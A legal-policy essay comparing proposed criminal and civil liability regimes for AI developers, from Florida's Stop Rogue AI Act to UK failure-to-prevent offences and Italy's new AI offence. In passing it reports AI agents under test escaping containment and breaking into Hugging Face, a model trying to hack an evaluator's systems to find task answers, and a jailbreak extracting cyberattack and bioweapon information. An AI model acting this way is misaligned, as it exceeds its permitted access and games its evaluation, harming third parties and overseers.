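James Uthmeier, who is investigating OpenAI over the shooting, has in effect conceded that current law may not be enough. On 8 September 2026, he and Mark Glass, the head of the state police, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, a state law that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (WFTV, *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots*, 2026).

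WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reported that the defendants would be companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings. This standard resembles one half of Diamantis's test for attributing an algorithm's conduct to a company; he would also ask who benefits from it. The "practical control" standard would plainly cover OpenAI, which controls ChatGPT. It might not cover a developer that published a model for others to download, because whoever runs the model can change its safety settings.

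The penalties are heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the company's business in Florida. They suit a large company better than the fines in most homicide statutes do. A monitor can change how a company works, which a $10,000 fine can't, and losing Florida, the third most populous state, would hurt any consumer business. Suspension would also hurt millions of customers, so judges would probably reserve it for companies that ignored earlier orders.

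#### What counts as a chatbot's crime

Journalists have described the conduct covered by the Florida attorney general's proposal in ways that would make quite different laws. FOX 35 Orlando (2026) reports in *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* that the proposal covers AI products that people *use to facilitate* crimes. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, describes chatbots that *engage in* criminal activity. A burglar who asks a chatbot for directions to a house has used it to facilitate a crime, but prosecuting the company for that would be absurd. A chatbot that urges a hesitant user to go through with a murder is closer to engaging in a crime.

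A chatbot can't commit a crime in the ordinary sense, because most crimes require a guilty mind. The legislature would have two main ways around this. It could ask jurors to imagine a person who gave the same answers and decide whether that person would be guilty. This would make a legal test of Uthmeier's remark that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were human, but jurors would have to infer the intentions of an imaginary person. Or the legislature could require no mental state beyond the user's, so that a company in control of a chatbot would be criminally liable for any crime the chatbot materially helped with. That would be easier to prove, but it would impose strict liability for even the most serious crimes.

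Uthmeier defends the law by arguing that companies must answer for how they design and control their technology (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). This suggests a third possibility, punishing the company for its own fault in designing or supervising the chatbot. It would be the fairest of the three and the easiest to defend in court.

A prosecutor using the law after another shooting would still have to prove that the chatbot's answers contributed to the crime. Section 230 would also remain an obstacle, because a state statute can't remove a federal protection. If the Hugging Face break-in were repeated, the state would have to show that a law about chatbots covers agents that are being tested, and that part of the offence took place in Florida.

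Uthmeier can't introduce a bill himself, so a member of the legislature would have to sponsor it. The next regular session begins in March 2027.

### Offences of building the wrong AI

Some proposals would punish companies for creating a system, regardless of what it does later. Tennessee's SB 1493, filed in December 2025, would make it a crime to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide, or to develop an emotional relationship with a user. This would apply even if no one was harmed or ever talked to the chatbot. As introduced, the offense would be a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder in Tennessee, with a minimum sentence of 15 years.

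Knowledge is easier to prove here than in most of the offences discussed so far, because engineers know what they are training a model to do. But no company trains a model to encourage homicide, and the bill would not cover a model that does so by accident. The provision on emotional relationships would apply to many more developers, since some of them openly sell companionship. A minimum sentence of 15 years for that is hard to justify when the GUARD Act would impose only a fine for a chatbot that drives a child to suicide.

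The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that surpasses human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause development of advanced AI. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the ban would cover systems already in use.

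A ban of this kind works like the laws against making explosives without a licence. Those laws exist because explosives are dangerous, but a prosecutor does not have to show that anything exploded. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would matter mainly as evidence that a model had a forbidden trait. The company's state of mind about the victim would be irrelevant, although a fair criminal version of the ban would require the company to have known what it was building. That requirement would be difficult to meet, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

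Most criminal bills about AI target its users. For example, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed as pending in August, would make it an offence to impersonate someone with AI to obtain money (WGMD, *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act*). Anyone who does this already has a criminal purpose, so the usual difficulty about intent does not arise.

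### Objections to the AI Agent Accountability Act

A company needs to know in advance what would make it a criminal, and there is no agreed list of reasonable safeguards for hacking agents. This worries small developers most, since they can't afford every precaution a jury might later think of. But criminal law often depends on what is reasonable. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a similar objection to competition law, and Justice Holmes observed that a person's fate often depends on guessing correctly how a jury will judge a matter of degree. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by having an agency publish minimum standards, such as a physically separate network and a person with the power to stop the test. Hawley answers complaints that the companies should not be responsible by comparing agents with other products. He told the hearing that if a company makes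 an agent "in a reckless kind of way" and it crashes an emergency room, the people who made it should answer for it.

**Technology neutrality.** Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who doubts that the CFAA fits the break-ins, also doubted that Congress should amend it for one technology. Suppose two companies each accidentally let a program escape from a test, one an AI agent and the other an old-fashioned worm, and each program wrecks the same hospital's computers. Only the AI agent's company would be guilty under the bill. Companies would also argue about which programs count as agents. The bill's supporters can reply that a worm does roughly what its author programmed it to do, while an agent picks targets that nobody chose, so agents need a rule that does not depend on anyone's choice of target. That is a good reason to drop the requirement of intentional access, but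 it applies equally to any program that is dangerous enough.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can run a copy. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor them nor recall the model. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers in a joint letter not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts this. The British security firm Mindgard demonstrated what critics fear by getting Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to give dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

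The bill would put developers of open models in a difficult position, however courts read "reasonable." If it means whatever is practicable for an open model, the models that are easiest to misuse would face the weakest standard. If it means safeguards that work, publishing any model with strong hacking capabilities might be a crime. A court could take a middle course by asking what the developer did before release, such as whether it excluded instructions for cyberattacks from the training data. The bill would affect American developers first, because American prosecutors could charge a Chinese company but would find it hard to bring anyone to trial.

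Developers sometimes have to switch off a model's safeguards to test how dangerous it is. If a jury could treat that alone as a failure to take reasonable care, companies might test less, or test only models that pose little danger. Outside evaluators would have even more reason to stop testing, since they would share the risk of prosecution but not the profits. Congress could avoid much of this by stating that good containment counts as a safeguard, whatever the model's settings.

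The developer's offence would, however, improve the incentive to test in one respect. A charge of recklessness favours a company that never looked for the danger. Under a "should have known" standard, a company that skipped the test is no better off than one that ran it, and either can avoid liability only by having adequate safeguards.

The bill does less for disclosure. At the hearing, Paul Ohm pointed out that the law does not require AI companies to report that someone has hacked their most advanced models or that an adversary has used them. If disclosing a failed test could mean confessing to a crime, lawyers would advise more companies to wait, as Google did, until journalists asked.

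Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing worried mainly about competition with China. Rick Scott of Florida said that the United States had to stay competitive because the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", and Joni Ernst of Iowa said that the country must not fall behind. Neither explained why liability for break-ins would slow American companies much, and a rule requiring them to seal their test networks would cost little compared with what they spend on computing. The objection is stronger against a vague offence that could put engineers in prison, because some of them might go to work elsewhere. According to 葉, Hawley's answer is that liability would make the companies pay more attention to safety.

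Ohm took a position between the two sides. He told the senators that criminal law had a place, but that hacking offences were written for human offenders and their intent requirement could limit their use. He put more weight on civil claims. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair and deceptive practices, and he thought state courts could adapt old principles of liability to new facts. LaCasse reports that he also suggested Congress let consumers sue developers and operators under the CFAA when an agent attacks. Consumers could then be compensated without anyone having to decide who deserves punishment. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley also wanted product liability standards for developers, so he and Ohm differ mainly over how much to rely on prosecution.

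### Proposals to shield developers

Other proposals would protect developers who were merely careless. The clearest example is Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. It would shield the developer of an advanced model from liability for a "critical harm" if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan and a transparency report. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It includes harm from an AI acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

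The bill would not protect reckless developers, so it would take little away from prosecutors, who can rarely charge anything less than recklessness today. Its main effect would be on civil claims. If a developer carelessly let its agents disable a hospital and one patient died, the patient's family could sue for negligence, but if 200 patients died, the shield would apply and their families could not sue. The shield would therefore remove the threat of damages where the harm is greatest. Supporters can argue that no company could pay for a real catastrophe and that published safety plans are worth having.

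A repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would fall far below the threshold, so SB 3444 would make no difference to it.

In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower exemption in 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish enough about how the products work. This exemption, too, would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, goes further towards requiring intent. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI in a way that *intentionally aims* to encourage violence, self-harm or crime. The penalties are civil, but the state must prove that aim, a mental state that most criminal statutes do not require. Florida's case against OpenAI would fail under the Texas rule on the facts now public.

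#### The White House and federal pre-emption

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises to new rules. On 29 September AI executives signed a commitment at the White House, accepting that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely. The document lists controls and audits that each company should have. Trump called it "morally binding", but breaking it is not an offence. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, wanted something firmer than "empty declarations". Without new rules, the main legal check on a careless developer is a lawsuit after the harm has happened.

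In March 2026, the administration recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, which would limit some of those cases as well. The Florida investigation and the Stop Rogue AI Act fit that description almost exactly. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Such a bill would probably leave general manslaughter laws in place but might override laws written specifically for chatbots.

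Hawley attacked the companies for asking for an exemption from competition law as part of any national AI law. He told the hearing that they say their product is out of control and then say they are not responsible for it. An exemption from competition law would let rival companies agree on safety measures, or on a slower pace, without breaking the rules against collusion, but it would not protect any of them from a claim over a break-in. His suspicion is still understandable, because companies that could agree on safety could also agree on what counts as reasonable, and a jury might later judge them by that standard.

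### The criminal proposals compared

The table covers proposals that would punish companies for a chatbot's or agent's behaviour, or for training it to behave in a harmful way.

| Proposal and defendant | Conduct and harm | Mental state | Penalty | Defences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act: operators | Running an agent that causes damage or loss by hacking | Recklessness, or possibly knowledge | Criminal penalties, with prison according to Murphy; civil liability | Justified risk, if recklessness is the test | Announced October 2026 |
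| AI Agent Accountability Act: developers | Lacking reasonable safeguards against hacking | Knew or should have known that the agent could hack; recklessness in some accounts | As for operators | Reasonable safeguards | Announced October 2026 |
| GUARD Act: companies offering chatbots to the public | Offering a chatbot that sexually exploits minors or induces them to self-harm or violence | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Fine of up to $250,000 per offence | No defence of reasonable precautions | Awaiting a vote in the full Senate |
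| Stop Rogue AI Act (Florida): companies with practical control of a chatbot | Chatbot takes part in a crime | Depends on the final wording | Fines, payments to victims, a monitor, suspension in the state | Depends on the final wording | Proposed September 2026 |
| SB 1493 (Tennessee): anyone who trains an AI | Training it to encourage suicide or homicide, or to form emotional relationships; no harm needed | Knowledge | At least 15 years in prison | None specific to AI | Filed December 2025 |

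## Failure-to-prevent and strict liability offences as alternatives to intent

Most of the American bills would still require a prosecutor to prove what somebody at the company knew or should have known. Under a British failure-to-prevent offence, a company is guilty if someone acting for it commits a particular crime, unless it proves that it took proper precautions. It can be guilty even if its directors knew nothing about the crime. Parliament has created such offences for bribery, tax evasion and fraud, and Slabe wants legislators to create one for AI.

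### How a failure-to-prevent offence works

Suppose a British engineering firm hires a consultant abroad to help it win a contract, and the consultant bribes an official. The firm's directors never ask what he did. Under the old identification rule, the firm was not criminally liable unless someone at the top was involved, so its directors had good reason not to ask.

Under section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*, a company is guilty if a person "associated" with it bribes someone to win business or a business advantage for the company. Anyone who performs services for the company is associated with it, so a consultant counts as much as an employee. The company's only defence is to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

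The prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the consultant committed bribery, including that he had a guilty mind, even if nobody ever charges him. It does not have to prove that anyone at the company had a guilty mind.

Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, in force since 1 September 2025, extends failure-to-prevent liability to fraud. A company is liable only if the associate who commits the fraud intends to benefit the company or a client he is serving on its behalf. The offence is punishable only by a fine and covers only large organisations, which must meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The company has a defence if its fraud prevention procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances, or if it was reasonable to have none.

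### What the cases show

The Bribery Act has produced some very large penalties but few cases and hardly any trials. The table lists some of the best-known cases under the bribery offence and the first under the tax offence.

| Company | Offence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Skansen Interiors | Bribery | Convicted by a jury in 2018; no penalty |
| Airbus | Bribery | Deferred prosecution in 2020; £991 million in the UK |
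| Petrofac | Bribery | Guilty plea to seven offences in 2021 |
| Entain | Bribery | Deferred prosecution in 2023; £585 million, plus costs and a donation |
| Ultra Electronics | Bribery | Deferred prosecution in 2026; £10 million, plus costs |
| United Insurance Brokers | Bribery | Trial due in June 2027 |
| Bennett Verby | Tax evasion | Trial provisionally due in September 2027 |

The figures for Airbus and Entain come from Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026*, a guide for lawyers. The investigation of Ultra took eight years. New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) lists Ultra's settlement as only the 12th deferred prosecution agreement for any offence since Britain introduced them. According to Mondaq's *What is to come from the SFO in 2026*, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which handles most of these cases, has convicted only one individual after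 a company admitted wrongdoing in such an agreement.

Skansen appears to be the only company to have argued the "adequate procedures" defence before a jury. It was a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, and its managing director had paid bribes to win office contracts. A new chief executive found out and reported the firm to the police. Skansen argued that a small business working from one open-plan office did not need a detailed policy to tell people that bribery was wrong. The jury convicted the firm, but the judge imposed no punishment because it was dormant by then and had no money.

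If the case against United Insurance Brokers goes to trial, it will be the first of the SFO's own section 7 cases to be heard by a jury, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery*. The tax offence had existed for almost eight years before Bennett Verby appeared in court in a case that Mayer Brown (2025) called a landmark.

The fraud offence is too new to judge. Warlow and Clegg, in *The failure to prevent fraud offence*, found no charges or confirmed investigations six months after it took effect. They were not surprised, because the offence does not cover earlier frauds and corporate investigations are slow. The Serious Fraud Office (2026) refused to confirm or deny whether it had opened any investigations when asked under freedom of information law.

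The small number of prosecutions could mean that companies have learned to prevent bribery, or that prosecutors seldom catch those that fail to. Slabe accepts that offences like these rarely produce convictions and thinks their purpose is to change how companies behave. Because most cases settle, prosecutors have had far more influence than juries over what counts as adequate prevention. A lawyer advising an AI developer on a similar defence would have very little case law to go on.

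### Fraud by people who use AI

A company's use of AI can already make a conviction under section 199 more likely. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives the example of a listed company that uses AI to draft an announcement to investors. The draft describes a large project as a signed and profitable contract. The finance director knows the other side has not signed, but he approves the draft because he expects them to sign and wants the share price to rise. He plans to blame the software if anyone complains. The negotiations then collapse.

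The director may well have committed fraud, even though a machine wrote the statement, because he knew it was untrue or might be. He meant the company to benefit, so the company is guilty too unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. WilmerHale expects investigators to ask who had to check AI-generated statements and against what. They would also read the director's prompts. If he had asked for "a positive investor update", that prompt could be evidence of dishonesty that would not exist if he had written the announcement himself.

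Suppose instead that the software generated a fictitious contract and the director, after checking the file he had been given, honestly believed it was real. Investors would lose just as much, but the company would not have failed to prevent fraud, because nobody would have committed it. An associate under section 199 has to be a person, so if 700 AI agents defrauded a bank without any human wanting them to, their developer would not be liable under that section.

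### Slabe's proposal

Slabe's offence would remove the need for a human wrongdoer. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include releasing the system publicly and using it internally, such as in a test. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. Slabe describes this as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed.

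The offence would also cover chatbots. Florida would have to prove that ChatGPT's answers materially contributed to the deaths at Florida State University, but not that anyone at OpenAI knew of the gunman. OpenAI would then have to justify its safeguards against users planning violence.

#### The Hugging Face intrusion under Slabe's offence

OpenAI built and ran the agents, so the second element would be easy to prove. The first depends on the threshold for harm, which Slabe leaves open. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, July 2026) described the data then known to be stolen as fairly benign, since it consisted of answers to a benchmark. If the threshold were $5,000, as for some offences under the CFAA, the cost of repairs would almost certainly meet it. If it were $10 million or a serious injury, the prosecution would probably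 fail before OpenAI had to explain its precautions. Slabe presumably has a low threshold in mind, because he wants a criminal court to decide whether the precautions in the 2026 break-ins were reasonable.

If the case got past the threshold, the trial would be about OpenAI's precautions. The company could show that it had tried to keep the agents off the internet, and point out that others have had similar trouble. Porcaro mentions that a model under test at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems to find the answers to an impossible task. But OpenAI would have to justify sharing a misconfigured package service among its agents and letting the test go on after the alarm in June. On the facts now public, it would probably fail to prove due diligence, so a conviction is much more likely than under the CFAA.

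Anthropic's incidents would raise a drafting problem, because a court might have to decide whether Anthropic or Irregular had deployed Claude in the tests. The offence would cover a developer that published a model for strangers to run, since public release counts as deployment. But it would not cover a business that carelessly runs somebody else's agents, because Slabe requires a defendant to have both developed and deployed the system. Companies might also try to avoid liability by putting development and deployment in separate subsidiaries.

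#### Harm without wrongdoing

Section 7 applies only if somebody has paid a bribe, which is wrong in itself. Slabe's offence has no equivalent requirement, and an AI system can cause large losses without any wrongdoing. If a retailer's AI finds a way to sell shoes at half the usual price, a rival may go bankrupt through ordinary competition. The retailer should not have to prove in a criminal court that it took precautions against that loss.

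Legislators could avoid this by listing the kinds of conduct that count, such as entering a computer without permission or interfering with medical equipment. That would also give companies clearer warning of what they must prevent. Such an offence might not need a harm threshold. With a threshold, a company that runs a very unsafe test but happens to cause too little harm to meet it commits no crime, as is usually the case under the present law on gross negligence.

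### Strict criminal liability

A legislature could also remove the defence and make a company guilty of any serious harm its AI causes, however careful the company was. This would make trials much simpler, because jurors would not have to decide how a competent team contains thousands of agents. It would also remove one reason for a company to avoid looking for dangers, which is that prosecutors could use its test reports to prove carelessness.

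American courts presume that Congress does not intend strict liability for serious crimes. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings from an Air Force bombing range in Michigan and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge told jurors that this was no defence to converting government property. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the link between crime and a guilty mind was no "provincial or transient notion". He accepted an exception for regulatory offences, such as selling impure food, where penalties are usually small and a conviction does little damage to a person's reputation.

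*Staples v. United States* (1994) has a closer parallel in AI. Police found that Harold Staples owned a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically. He had not registered it, as the law required, and faced up to ten years in prison. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it. The Court held that the government had to prove he knew of the features that made it a machine gun. A developer could make much the same argument if its model turned out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had noticed.

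Both decisions interpreted statutes, so Congress could still impose strict liability if it said so clearly. But people take a conviction to mean that the offender did something blameworthy. Strict liability would give careful and careless developers the same criminal record, so people would learn less from a conviction, and careful developers would have reason to resent theirs. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability partly for this reason. He also worries that it would deter useful work, since AI has many more benefits than an activity like transporting nuclear waste.

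Supporters can answer that the traditional objection is about people. Staples faced up to ten years in prison, but a company can't be imprisoned or feel guilt. If the offence applied only to companies and carried only a fine, as section 199 does, nobody would be imprisoned without being at fault. A company also chooses its business, and it can insure against some of the costs or raise its prices to cover them.

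This reply answers the objection about prison better than the objection about blame. A conviction would harm shareholders and employees even if their company had done nothing to deserve it, and some governments might refuse to give the company contracts. If the aim is only to make the company pay, the state could impose a civil penalty without calling the company a criminal. Strict liability is easier to justify for narrow duties that a company can easily make sure it meets. Slabe himself would allow it for missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit.

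*R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978) concerned a Canadian city whose rubbish contractor had polluted a creek. The Supreme Court of Canada held that for most regulatory offences the prosecution need not prove a mental state, but the defendant can escape conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. Slabe's offence would work in much the same way, although he intends it for much more serious harm.

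### Weil's civil alternative

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability through civil damages. He proposes that courts treat developing the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes blasting with dynamite. Developers would then pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

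Strict liability gives a company a reason to consider whether to run a test at all, as well as how carefully to run it. Suppose a careful test still has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $50 million of damage, which is an expected loss of $5,000, and the test is worth $3,000 to the company. The company runs the test under a negligence rule, because a careful company owes nothing for the damage, but not under strict liability, because it would have to pay. Damages suit this purpose better than fines because they vary with the harm.

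Weil also addresses disasters too large for any company to pay for. He would let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss is $100,000 per test. If one test in 1,000 causes an ordinary break-in, adding $100 million to the damages for each break-in would make the company pay for that expected loss before any disaster happens. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could then be expensive, even though that one did little damage. However, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

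Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, makes a similar case for strict liability and would let victims recover from both the company hosting a model and the user running it. But he notes that courts have traditionally applied it to physical harm, and the break-ins mostly affected data. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Civil liability also depends on a victim willing to sue, and Hugging Face was not.

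### Offences that punish the company's own lapse

Slabe's offence requires harm and section 7 requires someone else's crime, but a legislature can instead make it an offence to neglect a particular duty. As Slabe points out, a bank in the United States already commits a federal crime if it wilfully fails to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty to such a failure in 2024. The prosecution must prove wilfulness, but not that the bank wanted to help any criminal.

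#### The Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised model of self-driving car has a company responsible for how it drives. If a car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution. The regulator can impose a financial penalty on the company or order it to fix the fault, but the company has not committed a crime by building a car that made a mistake.

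The criminal offences concern safety information. A company is guilty if it gives the authorities false or misleading information relevant to a vehicle's safety, or withholds information it was required to give. The prosecution need not prove that anyone meant to deceive, but the company has a defence if it proves it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A more serious offence applies in some cases where someone dies or is seriously injured.

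American prosecutors charged Cruise with intending to influence an investigation through its report on a crash in San Francisco. Under a British-style offence, they would have had to show only that the report was misleading because it left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise would then have had to prove that it had taken proper care over the report. An AI developer under a similar law would be liable if it told a regulator, without checking, that its test network was sealed when it was not. But the law would first have to require developers to give regulators such information, which it rarely does now.

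#### Italy's new offence

Italy has gone further and made it a crime to omit safety measures for some AI systems. Law 132 of September 2025 authorised the government to create such offences where the omission endangers people or the state. The government did so in Legislative Decree 160 of 2026, whose new rules apply from 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The decree also creates a presumption in civil cases that a breach of the rules caused the damage.

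Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, a commentary on the draft decree, explains the new article 437-bis of the penal code. It applies to anyone who designs, trains, produces, sells or professionally uses a high-risk AI system and omits suitable technical safeguards or the necessary human oversight. The omission must create a concrete danger, but nobody has to be hurt. If the danger is to an individual's life or safety, the sentence is one to five years in prison. It is two to eight years for a danger to public safety or the security of the state. The offence normally requires intent, but gross negligence is enough for a reduced sentence. (The government changed the rules for professional users before approving the final text.)

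Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to rank emergency calls and has nobody check the rankings. The software puts a man with a heart attack at the bottom of the list, and he survives only because a paramedic happens to notice the mistake. If the managers were grossly negligent but had not thought about the danger, they could face prison in Italy, while few American prosecutors could charge them with anything.

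Companies are liable as well. The draft set fines of 600 to 1,000 units. Under Italy's general law on corporate liability, a unit is worth between €258 and €1,549, so the fines would range from roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million. Courts can also bar a company from public contracts or suspend its licences. Rinaldini notes that an Italian company can be liable even if nobody identifies the individual who committed the offence, which could matter when several teams share responsibility for a system. The company can defend itself by showing that it had an effective compliance programme.

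The offence would still not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in. It takes its definition of "high-risk" from the EU's AI Act, where the term covers safety components of regulated products and uses such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure. An agent taking a hacking test fits none of these categories. Italy could therefore punish an ambulance service that carelessly used AI to dispatch ambulances, but might have no AI offence for a developer whose agents broke into that service's systems and disabled it.

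### Objections to a defence based on precautions

#### Paper compliance

A company may respond to a due diligence defence by producing documents instead of improving safety. Kimberly Krawiec, an American legal scholar, argued in 2003 that many compliance programmes were largely cosmetic and let companies reduce their liability without changing their conduct. An AI developer could write a 200-page containment policy and train everyone on it, but still not give the engineer on duty the authority to stop a test.

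According to CMS, the SFO's guidance makes clear that having policies and controls does not automatically make a compliance programme effective. Airbus had written rules against bribery and still had to pay £991 million. A court judging an AI developer could look at what happened when the rules became inconvenient, including how often staff had stopped a test because of an alarm and what happened to the person who stopped it. The developer would find it harder to answer these questions with a document written for the trial.

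#### The burden of proof

If the burden of proof is reversed, courts will convict some companies that were careful. Suppose ten developers face separate trials, and the evidence in each suggests a 40% chance that the company took reasonable care. All ten fail to prove their defence, although about four probably took reasonable care. Under the ordinary burden, juries would acquit all ten, including about six that were careless.

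Those who support reversing the burden think the second result is worse when the defendant is a company, because the company knows what its engineers did and has the records, while the prosecution may have to reconstruct the behaviour of thousands of agents. British employers already have to prove that they did everything reasonably practicable to keep people safe. American law allows such a rule if the legislature drafts it properly. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), a man shot his estranged wife's companion, and the state required him to prove the extreme emotional disturbance that would reduce murder to manslaughter. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because the prosecution still had to prove every element of murder.

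The argument from access to evidence is weaker when a small developer kept poor records or a contractor holds the logs. It also would not justify reversing the burden of proof for an engineer who could go to prison. Slabe's proposal applies to companies, and legislators should keep that limit.

#### What counts as reasonable

The lack of agreed safeguards for AI agents is already an objection to the AI Agent Accountability Act, and it would also be a problem for a due diligence defence. Parliament dealt with similar uncertainty about bribery and fraud by requiring ministers to publish guidance. Mondaq's *New SFO guidance clarifies approach to compliance procedures* explains that the SFO judges a company's anti-bribery procedures by six principles in the bribery guidance. These include assessing risks, checking business partners and reviewing whether the procedures work.

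Similar principles for AI would be easy to write but difficult to apply. Bribery has changed little in a century, but a network secure enough to contain last year's AI agents may not contain this year's. Calo told Axios that norms on reasonable AI safety practices are still emerging. Competent engineers disagree about what a responsible lab should do, so Slabe is too confident in saying that such a lab would have little to worry about.

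Italy's offence punishes carelessness only when it is gross. Rinaldini supports this limit because treating every technical error as a crime would amount to strict liability and could drive the most cautious companies out of the market. She still fears that judges will interpret gross negligence too broadly. Italy created the offence before the EU's more demanding rules for high-risk systems took effect, so the first defendants may have to argue about what was necessary without the standards those rules are supposed to provide.

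If a regulator published minimum standards for AI tests, it would need to update them after each serious incident, and courts would judge a company by the version in force when it ran the test. But meeting the minimum should not be a complete defence, because a company often knows more about its own model than the regulator does. If its staff had seen agents escape the test environment through a flaw that the standards did not mention, a jury should be able to decide that reasonable care required the company to fix it.
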